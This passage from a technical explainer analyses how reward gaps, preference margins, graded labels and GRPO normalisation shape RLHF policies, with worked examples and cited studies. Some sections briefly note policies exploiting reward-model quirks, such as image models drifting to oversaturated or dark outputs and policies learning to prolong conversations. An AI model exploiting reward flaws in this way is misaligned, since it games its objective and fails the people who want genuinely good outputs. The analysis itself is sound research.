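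| Rewards for A, C and D | Chance of A at which the mixture overtakes C |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 1 | 75% |
| 19, 15, 3 | 75% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 33% |
| 100, 7, 1 | 6% |

The answers are in the same order in all four rows. Stretching or compressing the gaps could move the threshold to any value strictly between 0 and 100%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a corresponding result for tasks with a sequence of decisions. Preferences between lotteries determine the total reward of each possible sequence up to a positive affine transformation. Error-free comparisons of individual sequences determine only their order, which is not enough when outcomes are random.

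The weakest point in this argument is the independence condition. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires the same preference in both cases.

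Developers' preferences may also violate independence. Someone who wants varied poems may prefer an even mixture of two equally good poems to always getting the same one. Independence implies that the mixture is only as good as either poem, so no reward assigned to individual responses can express this preference. Continuity is also debatable if a developer considers some response too harmful to accept at any nonzero probability. But standard RLHF already maximises average reward, apart from the KL penalty, so anyone who uses it has in effect accepted these conditions for the reward part of the objective.

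### How gaps shape the policy under a KL penalty

The argument from lotteries concerns which of two policies is better. With a KL penalty, one can also calculate the best policy overall and see how it depends on the gaps. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from the optimal policy given earlier and shows that nothing can beat it. With its normalising factor written out, that policy is

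$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take any other policy $\pi$ and compare the probabilities that the policies give to one response. Leaving out *x* and *y* for brevity,

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{r}{\beta}+\log Z.$$

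Averaging over responses from $\pi$ turns the two logarithms of ratios into KL divergences. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique maximum is therefore at $\pi=\pi^*$. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which is automatic when the rewards have an upper limit (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

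A reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the reference policy's odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, because *Z* cancels. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The table shows the best policy for several sets of rewards with $\beta=2$.

| Rewards | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
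| 9, 8, 7, 1 | 26.7% | 32.4% | 39.4% | 1.5% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 23.0% | 27.9% | 33.8% | 15.4% |
| 18, 16, 14, 2 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 23.8% | under 0.1% |
| 100, 8, 7, 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The bad answer D is ten times as likely when the rewards are win counts as when they are the true qualities. Win counts and true qualities have the same gaps among A, B and C, so the odds among those three are the same in both rows. But the gap between C and D is 1 in win counts instead of 6, so it multiplies the odds of C over D by only $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.6, instead of $e^{6/2}$, or about 20.

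Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. The row for 18, 16, 14 and 2 therefore also describes the rewards 9, 8, 7 and 1 with $\beta=1$. Halving $\beta$ makes A the most common answer. A starts out a quarter as likely as C, and it overtakes C only if its reward exceeds C's by more than $\beta\log 4$, which is 2.8 when $\beta=2$ and 1.4 when $\beta=1$. The gap between their rewards is 2, which is large enough when $\beta=1$ but not when $\beta=2$. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to explain why reward training can cause seemingly sudden changes in behaviour.

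The identity from the proof also measures how much incorrect gaps lower the score. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy falls short of the best achievable score by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If quality is the true reward and $\beta=2$, the reference policy in the example scores 5.60 and the best policy scores 7.03. A policy trained to the optimum on win counts scores 6.57, about two thirds of the possible improvement. Tuning $\beta$ for the win counts helps, but even the best setting, around 1.1, achieves only about 84%, because lowering $\beta$ makes D rarer but also widens the gaps among A, B and C, which were already correct.

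These figures apply when the penalty is part of the reward and training reaches the optimum. They do not carry over directly to GRPO, whose normalisation leads to a different optimal policy, as Vojnovic and Yun show.

### Scale across prompts and overall

Correct gaps within a prompt do not guarantee a common scale across prompts or a suitable overall scale, although discussions of margins often treat these as one requirement. To separate them, let the slope and offset depend on the prompt:

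$$r(x,y)=b(x)\,q(x,y)+d(x).$$

The gaps within each prompt are correct as long as every $b(x)$ is positive. A common scale requires $b(x)$ to be the same for all prompts, and whether the overall scale is suitable depends on the size of that shared value. In every case, the offset $d(x)$ can vary between prompts. Wang and colleagues' proof requires only correct gaps within each prompt, because group normalisation cancels $b(x)$.

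A common reward scale across prompts matters when improving one prompt's answers makes another's worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points. The other has slightly better style on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 points each. The first model is far better overall, although it loses on two of the three prompts. If the reward model compresses its scale on the medical prompt by a factor of 500, the medical improvement counts for only 0.2 points and the second model has the higher total reward, 0.4 to 0.2, even though the gaps within every prompt are still in the right proportion.

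Whitfill and Slocum derive the need for a common scale by applying the four conditions of expected utility theory to preferences between whole language models. These preferences determine the reward except for one positive scaling factor shared by all prompts and a separate offset for each prompt. They also prove that no algorithm given only which of two responses is better can always choose the best available model. In the proof, two developers agree on every comparison of responses but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their data are identical, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often the problem arises.

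Some evidence suggests that real training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse. Zhao explains that the change in the log-odds of two responses relative to the reference policy, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the reward gap for which the policy would be optimal. DPO puts this implied gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. During one run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 held-out examples ended higher than it began. Some of these increases may be noise rather than a result of improvements on other examples.

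A further experiment used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Ordinary DPO received only the sign of each reward gap, while a modified version also received its size and trained the policy's implied reward gap to match it. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the modified version reached a mean true reward 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The advantage came mainly from pairs with medium and large gaps. Knowing gap sizes can therefore be very useful, though part of the benefit may come from the modified version's different loss function. The experiment does not establish whether those sizes can be recovered from human preference data. GRPO would also lose much of this information, since it rescales each prompt's rewards separately.

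The overall scale of the reward matters when it is combined with a KL penalty or other reward terms. Under a KL penalty, the scale determines how far the policy moves from the reference. In runs with explicit reasoning, Wang and colleagues multiplied each response's win count by a factor $\alpha$, normally 0.1, and added a bonus of 1 for following the required format. With eight responses per prompt, the largest possible reward for wins was 0.7, so a badly formatted answer could never outscore a well-formatted one. At $\alpha=1$, two extra wins would outweigh the format bonus.

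When Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 10, performance was stable up to 0.5 and gradually declined above 1. They suggest that large factors amplify noise and make the normalisation unstable. But they also prove that a factor that multiplies the whole reward cancels out. If these runs included the format bonus, a more likely explanation is that large values of $\alpha$ made the bonus too small to matter.

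### When the gaps matter little

When a task has only two levels of quality, such as right and wrong, there is only one quality gap. Any reward that gives all right answers one value and all wrong answers a lower value is therefore margin-aware within a prompt. It can still matter whether rewards use the same scale across prompts and how large that scale is.

The gaps also stop mattering when training can make the policy always give the best response. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without a penalty or other regularisation, an optimal policy can put all its probability on a single response. A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. With $\beta=0.2$ and the reference policy from the table, the best policy writes A 98.7% of the time and almost never writes D, whether the rewards are the true qualities or the win counts.

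This is rarely a good reason to ignore the gaps in practice. A weak penalty gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward model, and developers usually stop training long before the policy settles on one response. Skalse and colleagues note that the algorithms used in practice are often not guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be wise for a learned reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

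## What a preference margin measures

Margin awareness asks for reward gaps that match quality gaps, but a preference judgement records only which response won. A Bradley–Terry reward model still produces gaps of definite sizes, and inverting its formula shows what they represent. If judges prefer response *i* to response *j* with probability *P*, the gap is

$$r_i-r_j=\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is the log-odds that *i* wins. It measures how reliably judges pick *i*, which is not the same as how much better *i* is.

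Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer after someone corrects a spelling mistake in it. The margin is log 99, or about 4.6. Suppose a second edit replaces dangerous medical advice with sound advice, but only 60% of annotators prefer the new version because many of them don't notice the danger. The margin is log 1.5, or about 0.4. The trivial improvement gets a margin about eleven times as large as the important one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that better-informed annotators would not solve the problem. Nearly everyone would then choose the improved version in both cases, and the two edits would get about the same margin.

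### Agreement and intensity

The share of judges who prefer a response is a measure of agreement, while the size of the improvement is its intensity. The two coincide under a particular assumption about noise. Suppose a judge perceives each response's quality with a random error, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever response seems better. If *s* is the scale of the errors, then

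$$P=\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{s}\right)\quad\text{and so}\quad r_i-r_j=\frac{q_i-q_j}{s}.$$

The reward is then margin-aware, provided *s* is the same for every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that a broader model reduces to Bradley–Terry when the errors have this fixed shape. In the example, *s* differs greatly between the two pairs. If the spelling correction is worth 0.1 quality points and everyone can see it, *s* might be 0.02, which gives a margin of 5. If the medical correction is worth 5 points but is hard to recognise, *s* might be 12.5, which gives a margin of 0.4.

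A 60% majority can also reflect real disagreement instead of error. 60% of people might find a response much better while 40% find it slightly worse, or 60% might find it slightly better while 40% find it much worse. The margin is 0.4 in both cases, but the average benefit is larger in the first. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a judge to estimate the share of a population that would prefer each response, without assuming Bradley–Terry. This suits a developer who wants to please as many people as possible, but the share, like the margin, doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a response.

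### Why margins can grow without limit

Even as a measure of agreement, a learned margin is often unreliable. If *k* out of *n* annotators prefer a response, the margin that best fits their votes is log(*k*/(*n* − *k*)), which is 1.4 for four votes out of five and 4.6 for 99 out of 100. If the vote is unanimous, the best margin is infinite for five voters as well as for five hundred, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

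Most preference datasets contain a single comparison for each pair, so they record no disagreement about any individual pair. The reward model can learn about noise only from similar pairs with conflicting labels. If it orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the loss further. The size of the margins then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores, neither of which is related to quality.

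*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the resulting overconfidence. A standard Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters sometimes ranked the wrong response first by a margin of 20. Taken literally, that margin means odds of about 485 million to one in favour of the wrong response.

### Asking people how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum conclude from their impossibility proof that developers need cardinal feedback, meaning judgements of how large an improvement is. They reject ordinary rating scales, because a 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1 out of 5. They propose using money instead, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one.

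They asked five labellers to state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands, and some labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. The resulting dataset has more than 25,000 judgements of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots. Labellers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time for each judgement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation and fit the reward by minimising

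$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2,$$

where *w* is the amount for moving from *y* to *y′*. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this has its minimum at a finite gap, namely *w*. They prove that with complete data, maximising this reward always selects the best available model, on the assumption that each extra dollar has the same value to the person stating the amount.

The researchers' most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The gap is much larger than the standard errors, but the researchers had piloted several versions of the test and expanded the one that looked promising.

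Results from full training on the human data are weaker. The two methods identified the preferred response in held-out pairs almost equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each pair by its stated value put cardinal training ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%. It did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as expected if it prioritizes important improvements. On Arena-Hard it won 5.9% of comparisons, against 3.8% for the other method. However, the accuracy figures deserve little weight, because with a stronger KL penalty both methods identified the preferred response only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

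Whitfill and Slocum also report that the cardinal model predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO did, and take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information. This is not a clean test, because DPO would do worse even if the amounts were pure noise. A model trained on them would learn to predict the average, while the unrelated variation in DPO's margins would add to its error. If the margins and the amounts had the same spread, the cardinal model's error would be half of DPO's.

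The most serious objection is that dividing by each labeller's standard deviation removes differences in wealth or in the use of numbers, but can also remove real differences in importance between labellers' judgements. If one labeller gets mostly medical questions and another mostly questions of style, a typical medical correction and a typical change of wording end up with the same value. The theory allows only one scaling factor for the whole reward, and separate factors for labellers who saw different prompts amount to separate factors for different prompts. Assigning prompts at random would reduce the problem, but the labellers would still need to care about similar things, and on a small shared set their judgements agreed only about 67% of the time.

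A price also doesn't correct a labeller's ignorance, because someone who doesn't notice that the medical advice is dangerous will offer little to have it replaced. In addition, the theory concerns a single developer's preferences, which five hired labellers may not share.

### Graded labels and margin losses

Graded labels, such as "slightly better" or "much better", are a cheaper source of information about intensity. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators per pair to choose among three strengths of preference in either direction. Agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread or no clear winner. Much of that increase is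 automatic, since the filter removes disagreement.

Developers have tried several ways to include these labels in the loss. In the table, Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The last column gives the value of Δ that minimises the loss when every label for a pair is the same.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Infinite |
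| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | Infinite |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Infinite |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open-weight chat model. Meta tested two sets of margins, and the larger set *m* to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At *m* = 3, a score gap of 3 produces a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 in the ordinary loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta found that the margin term improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference, and that the larger margins helped more. It dropped the term in its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the benefit shrank as the data grew. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning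 from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' scaled loss makes a "much better" pair count as much as three "slightly better" pairs. If each annotator's label entered the loss separately, the margin would partly reflect how strongly annotators prefer a response. Suppose 60 annotators call a response much better and 40 call it slightly worse. Weighting the votes gives 180 to 40, which raises the best gap from 0.4 to 1.5. But the researchers average the labels for each pair before training, so the weights mainly determine how much each pair influences the model.

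A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, when trained with either the ordinary or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7% with the ordinary loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 93.7% with the scaled loss. The gain did not clearly carry over to policies, since those trained with the corresponding versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with error bars of almost three points.

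Soft labels do give each pair a finite target. Setting *p* to 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, as in one published scheme, asks for gaps of 2.9 and 0.6. But the developer has simply chosen those values. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing from the data instead, with a statistical model called ordered logit. It places thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ along the scale of reward gaps, and mirror-image thresholds for preferences in the other direction. The probability of the middle label, "better", is

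$$\sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta).$$

With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a score gap of 2 gives a 20% chance of "slightly better", 35% of "better" and 27% of "much better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other response. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded label. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap falls in the interval for its label, the scores and thresholds grow without limit, so they penalize large thresholds.

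They compared this method with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. It had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons, one of the three older losses did in four, and a variant of the new method did in the other. In one setting, replacing the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with this method cut ranking errors from 433 to 282 and the average margin of an error from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in margin may be partly an effect of scale, because a penalty on the thresholds tends to shrink correct margins too.

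Ranking benchmarks are a poor test of these losses because they check only the order of responses. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one level of strength, benchmark accuracy barely changed. It is more relevant to test whether the gaps predict how strongly people prefer one response. On 448 held-out pairs, the new method predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The older losses were exactly right at most 16.1% of the time, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to their gaps. Chance would be about 14% with seven equally likely labels. Graded labels contain usable information about intensity, and the older losses seem to discard most of it. However, the thresholds are the same for every prompt, so "much better" counts equally for a poem and for medical advice.

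### Margins without human labels

Since graded labels are costly, some methods estimate the margin. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, first had GPT-4 grade the differences and used its grades in the margin loss. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test data. They then replaced the grades with the reward model's own average gap $\mu_B$ across the current batch of pairs. Any pair with a smaller gap gets the loss

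$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\mu_B),$$

and the rest keep the ordinary one. On the same test data this raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy by 6.3 points but a 7-billion-parameter model's by only 0.3.

This method works against margin awareness, whatever its effect on accuracy, because it pushes hardest on pairs with small gaps, including those whose responses really are almost equally good.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, a more promising source of information. A rater might say that the medical correction matters more than the spelling correction, and training then uses the gap for the spelling pair as the margin for the medical pair. This allows preference strength to be compared across prompts without requiring raters to share a numerical scale. Raters must still agree on which improvements matter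 more. In the paper's DPO version, unlimited margins also made the loss unstable.

### Ordinal probabilistic rewards

A further approach replaces the single score with a probability distribution over ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a language model reads one response and assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities of rating *s* for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

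$$-\log\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t),$$

the negative log-probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7. The chosen response comes out higher in three of the four combinations, so the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. The reward used afterwards is the average rating, 7.5 against 6.5.

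No gap can exceed 8 on this scale, but the loss does not determine how large the gap should be. The loss is zero whether the chosen response always gets a 7 and the rejected one a 6, or they always get a 9 and a 1. When the ratings are uncertain, training pushes them towards the two ends of the scale. The new loss improved benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model.

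The paper's second method adds information about absolute quality, which pairwise wins don't contain. Annotators label each response good, normal or bad, and training concentrates its score probabilities on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. If annotators labeled sky answers A, B and C good and D bad, training would aim for a gap of at least 4 between C and D and at most 2 between A and C. However, the developer chooses the boundaries, and the positions within each range still depend on training pressure.

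This second method cut the model's calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. At all four model sizes, it improved accuracy on a benchmark of checkable answers but lowered accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers suspect errors in their largely AI-generated quality labels. With detailed human labels for role-play, the method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.3% for Bradley–Terry and 67.9% for Bradley–Terry with a margin.

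### Token probabilities as rewards

A generative reward model can also supply a number, the probability it assigns to the label "A". Its training loss is lowest when this probability equals the share of annotators who would choose A, so at best the probability measures how much annotators agree. Using it as the reward also compresses large differences. If three responses beat a reference response by Bradley–Terry margins of 1, 3 and 5, their probabilities are 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, so the first increase of 2 in the margin adds 0.22 to the reward and the second adds only 0.04.

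The probabilities are also badly calibrated in practice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a judge's token probabilities on 490 pairs. Where the judge gave response A an average 3% chance of winning, A won 31% of the time. The average error across probability ranges was 0.27, compared with 0.12 when the researchers asked the judge to write out a probability. Token probabilities still carry information, and *CAMEL* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy rises steadily with the log-odds between its two possible verdicts. But this makes them a measure of confidence rather than of how much better one response is, because a judge can be certain about a trivial difference.

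Written reasoning makes the margin an even poorer measure of a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge would favour A in 70% of the analyses it might write. Once it has written one, the label is almost settled, and the probability of A might be 0.99 if the analysis favours A or 0.01 if it favours B. Averaged over many analyses, the probability of A is still about 0.7, but a single reading is close to 0 or 1 because the uncertainty is now mostly in which analysis the judge writes. Wang and colleagues blame this probability collapse for the weak results of their generative reward models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning sharpens a judge's distribution of verdicts and that this can be harmful.

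Removing the reasoning only partly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed it from 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's score rose 1.8 points on WildBench but fell 0.7 points on AlpacaEval2. Averaging over many analyses would restore the gradations but require more computation, and the result would still measure how consistently the judge reaches the same verdict.

Another option is to train the judge to output the size of the difference. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the judge gives each response a helpfulness score and makes a graded comparison between them. It earns 4 points for choosing the right side and loses points in proportion to how far its numbers are from their targets, with a gentler penalty for small errors. In 78% of groups, the judge's sampled verdicts all favored the same side, so only the numerical penalties could make their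 rewards differ.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the main goal should be calibration, meaning that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 are correct. For tasks with right and wrong answers, a calibrated reward is the expected quality of a response, and rewards are comparable across prompts. When quality comes in degrees, a calibrated probability that a response is preferred still doesn't measure how strongly it is preferred.

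### Reward or advantage

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that when people state a preference, they judge a decision by how far it falls short of the best one available, including its later consequences. A reward model trained on such preferences learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage resembles the advantage in GRPO, but its baseline is the best possible response instead of the average one, so its true value is never above zero.

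For instance, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question to an immediate answer because it will lead to a better answer later. The question's score then already includes the expected benefit of the later turns. For two responses to the same prompt, the baseline cancels, so the difference in their scores is the difference in their long-run value. Ordinary RLHF, which optimises each response separately, therefore works the same way under either interpretation.

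The difference matters if a developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. The best response at every turn should score zero, but Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary. If the best responses scored 2, ten good turns would total 20 points and two good turns 4, so the policy would learn to prolong conversations. Knox and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared using the learned function as a reward with choosing the action it scored highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the bias towards or against ending the task predicted which would do better.

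## How normalising advantages changes reward gaps

GRPO rescales the gaps between rewards before they affect the policy, whatever those gaps measure. Subtracting the group's mean removes the rewards' offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. The resulting advantages therefore don't indicate whether the original rewards were far apart or almost tied.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.816, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the rewards are instead 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are both a thousand times smaller, so the advantages are the same. Adding a constant of 0.0001 to the denominator would only reduce the largest advantage in the second case to 1.09.

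Normalising preserves the relative spacing of the rewards, and more of it in larger groups. With three responses, the advantages show only where the middle reward lies between the other two. With two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so they show only the order. Vojnovic and Yun show that, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO with groups of two maximises the chance that a new response gets a higher reward than one from the previous policy. With very large groups, it maximises the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards. A developer who uses small groups to save computation therefore also ignores most of the gaps.

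Normalising within each group removes differences in scale between prompts, whatever the group size. Suppose a second prompt has four answers with qualities of 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 and 8.1, so that every gap is a tenth of the corresponding gap between the answers about the sky. The table shows the advantages under three kinds of scaling, all after subtracting each group's mean. The batch standard deviation is calculated from the deviations in both groups together.

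| Scaling | Sky answers (9, 8, 7, 1) | Second prompt (8.9, 8.8, 8.7, 8.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 0.88, 0.56, 0.24, −1.69 | 0.88, 0.56, 0.24, −1.69 |
| None | 2.75, 1.75, 0.75, −5.25 | 0.28, 0.18, 0.08, −0.53 |
| Batch standard deviation | 1.24, 0.79, 0.34, −2.37 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.03, −0.24 |

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, gives the general rule. Group scaling makes the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose rewards differ, while batch scaling makes each group's total proportional to its share of the variance in the batch. In the example, the sky prompt accounts for 50% of the batch's squared advantages under group scaling and 99% under batch scaling.

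### Illusory advantage

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for a large advantage that comes from a negligible difference in reward. In text-to-image generation, which the paper studies, reward models usually score each image separately, and images made from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. These differences may reflect quirks of the reward model, which the policy learns to exploit.

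The paper's derivation puts a factor of $1/\sigma$ in front of the gradient, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and concludes that the gradient grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. This overstates the effect, because the rewards' deviations from the group mean, which are divided by $\sigma$, shrink along with it. A group of images with nearly equal rewards therefore produces an update about as large as a group with large differences. That is still a problem if the small differences are mostly noise, because the update should then be much smaller.

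They trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image model, with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and the images deteriorated sooner under it, as the explanation predicts, but two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

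A more informative test kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates within each group. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, but the score on UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark for how well images match their prompts, rose only from 63.62 to 64.32. It reached 69.46 with the further switch to a reward model that compares images directly, so most of the gain came from changing the reward model.

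The test also leaves the cause of the drift uncertain, because win rates magnify small gaps too. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 become win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, and after normalisation the advantages are again 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The conversion must have helped for another reason, perhaps because win rates limit the influence of outlying scores.

These results may not carry over fully to text. The researchers generated all eight images for a prompt from the same initial random noise, which probably made them more alike than eight written answers would be.

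### Signal, noise and the effect of removing the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse the same problem for text. They write each reward as

$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the response's true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Normalisation rescales this total to 1, so the share of the advantages' variance that comes from noise is

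$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes up about 1% of the total variance for the sky answers, whose qualities have a variance of 9.69, and 48% for the answers to the second prompt, whose qualities have a variance of 0.097. Group normalisation nevertheless gives the two prompts equal weight.

The division rescales signal and noise by the same factor, so the ratio between them within each group stays the same. It does harm by giving noisy groups as much influence as clean ones. Without the division, the noise is equally large in both groups but the sky prompt's signal is ten times as strong, so the sky prompt dominates the combined update.

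Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model and eight responses per prompt. In some runs, they multiplied each response's quality reward by a measure of how much it differed from the rest of its group in wording or meaning. The last column of the table gives the average number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of diversity.

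| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

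Removing the division improved every result except one, a drop of 0.9 points on Arena-Hard that is well within the margin of error. With the plain quality reward, scores rose by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval2 and 7.0 on Arena-Hard, although the Arena-Hard error ranges overlap slightly. Diversity changed little in that setting. The model produced 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after training with the division, and 2.28 after training without it. The division therefore explains little of the diversity lost in ordinary training, but it does seem to weaken a reward that explicitly favours diversity.

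In competition maths, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Their results support the second claim better than the first, since the division was merely harmless in maths. They also didn't measure how noisy their reward model was. Removing the division changes the size of updates and the weight of each prompt, and either change could have improved the results for reasons unrelated to noise.

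### Dr. GRPO and the weight of each prompt

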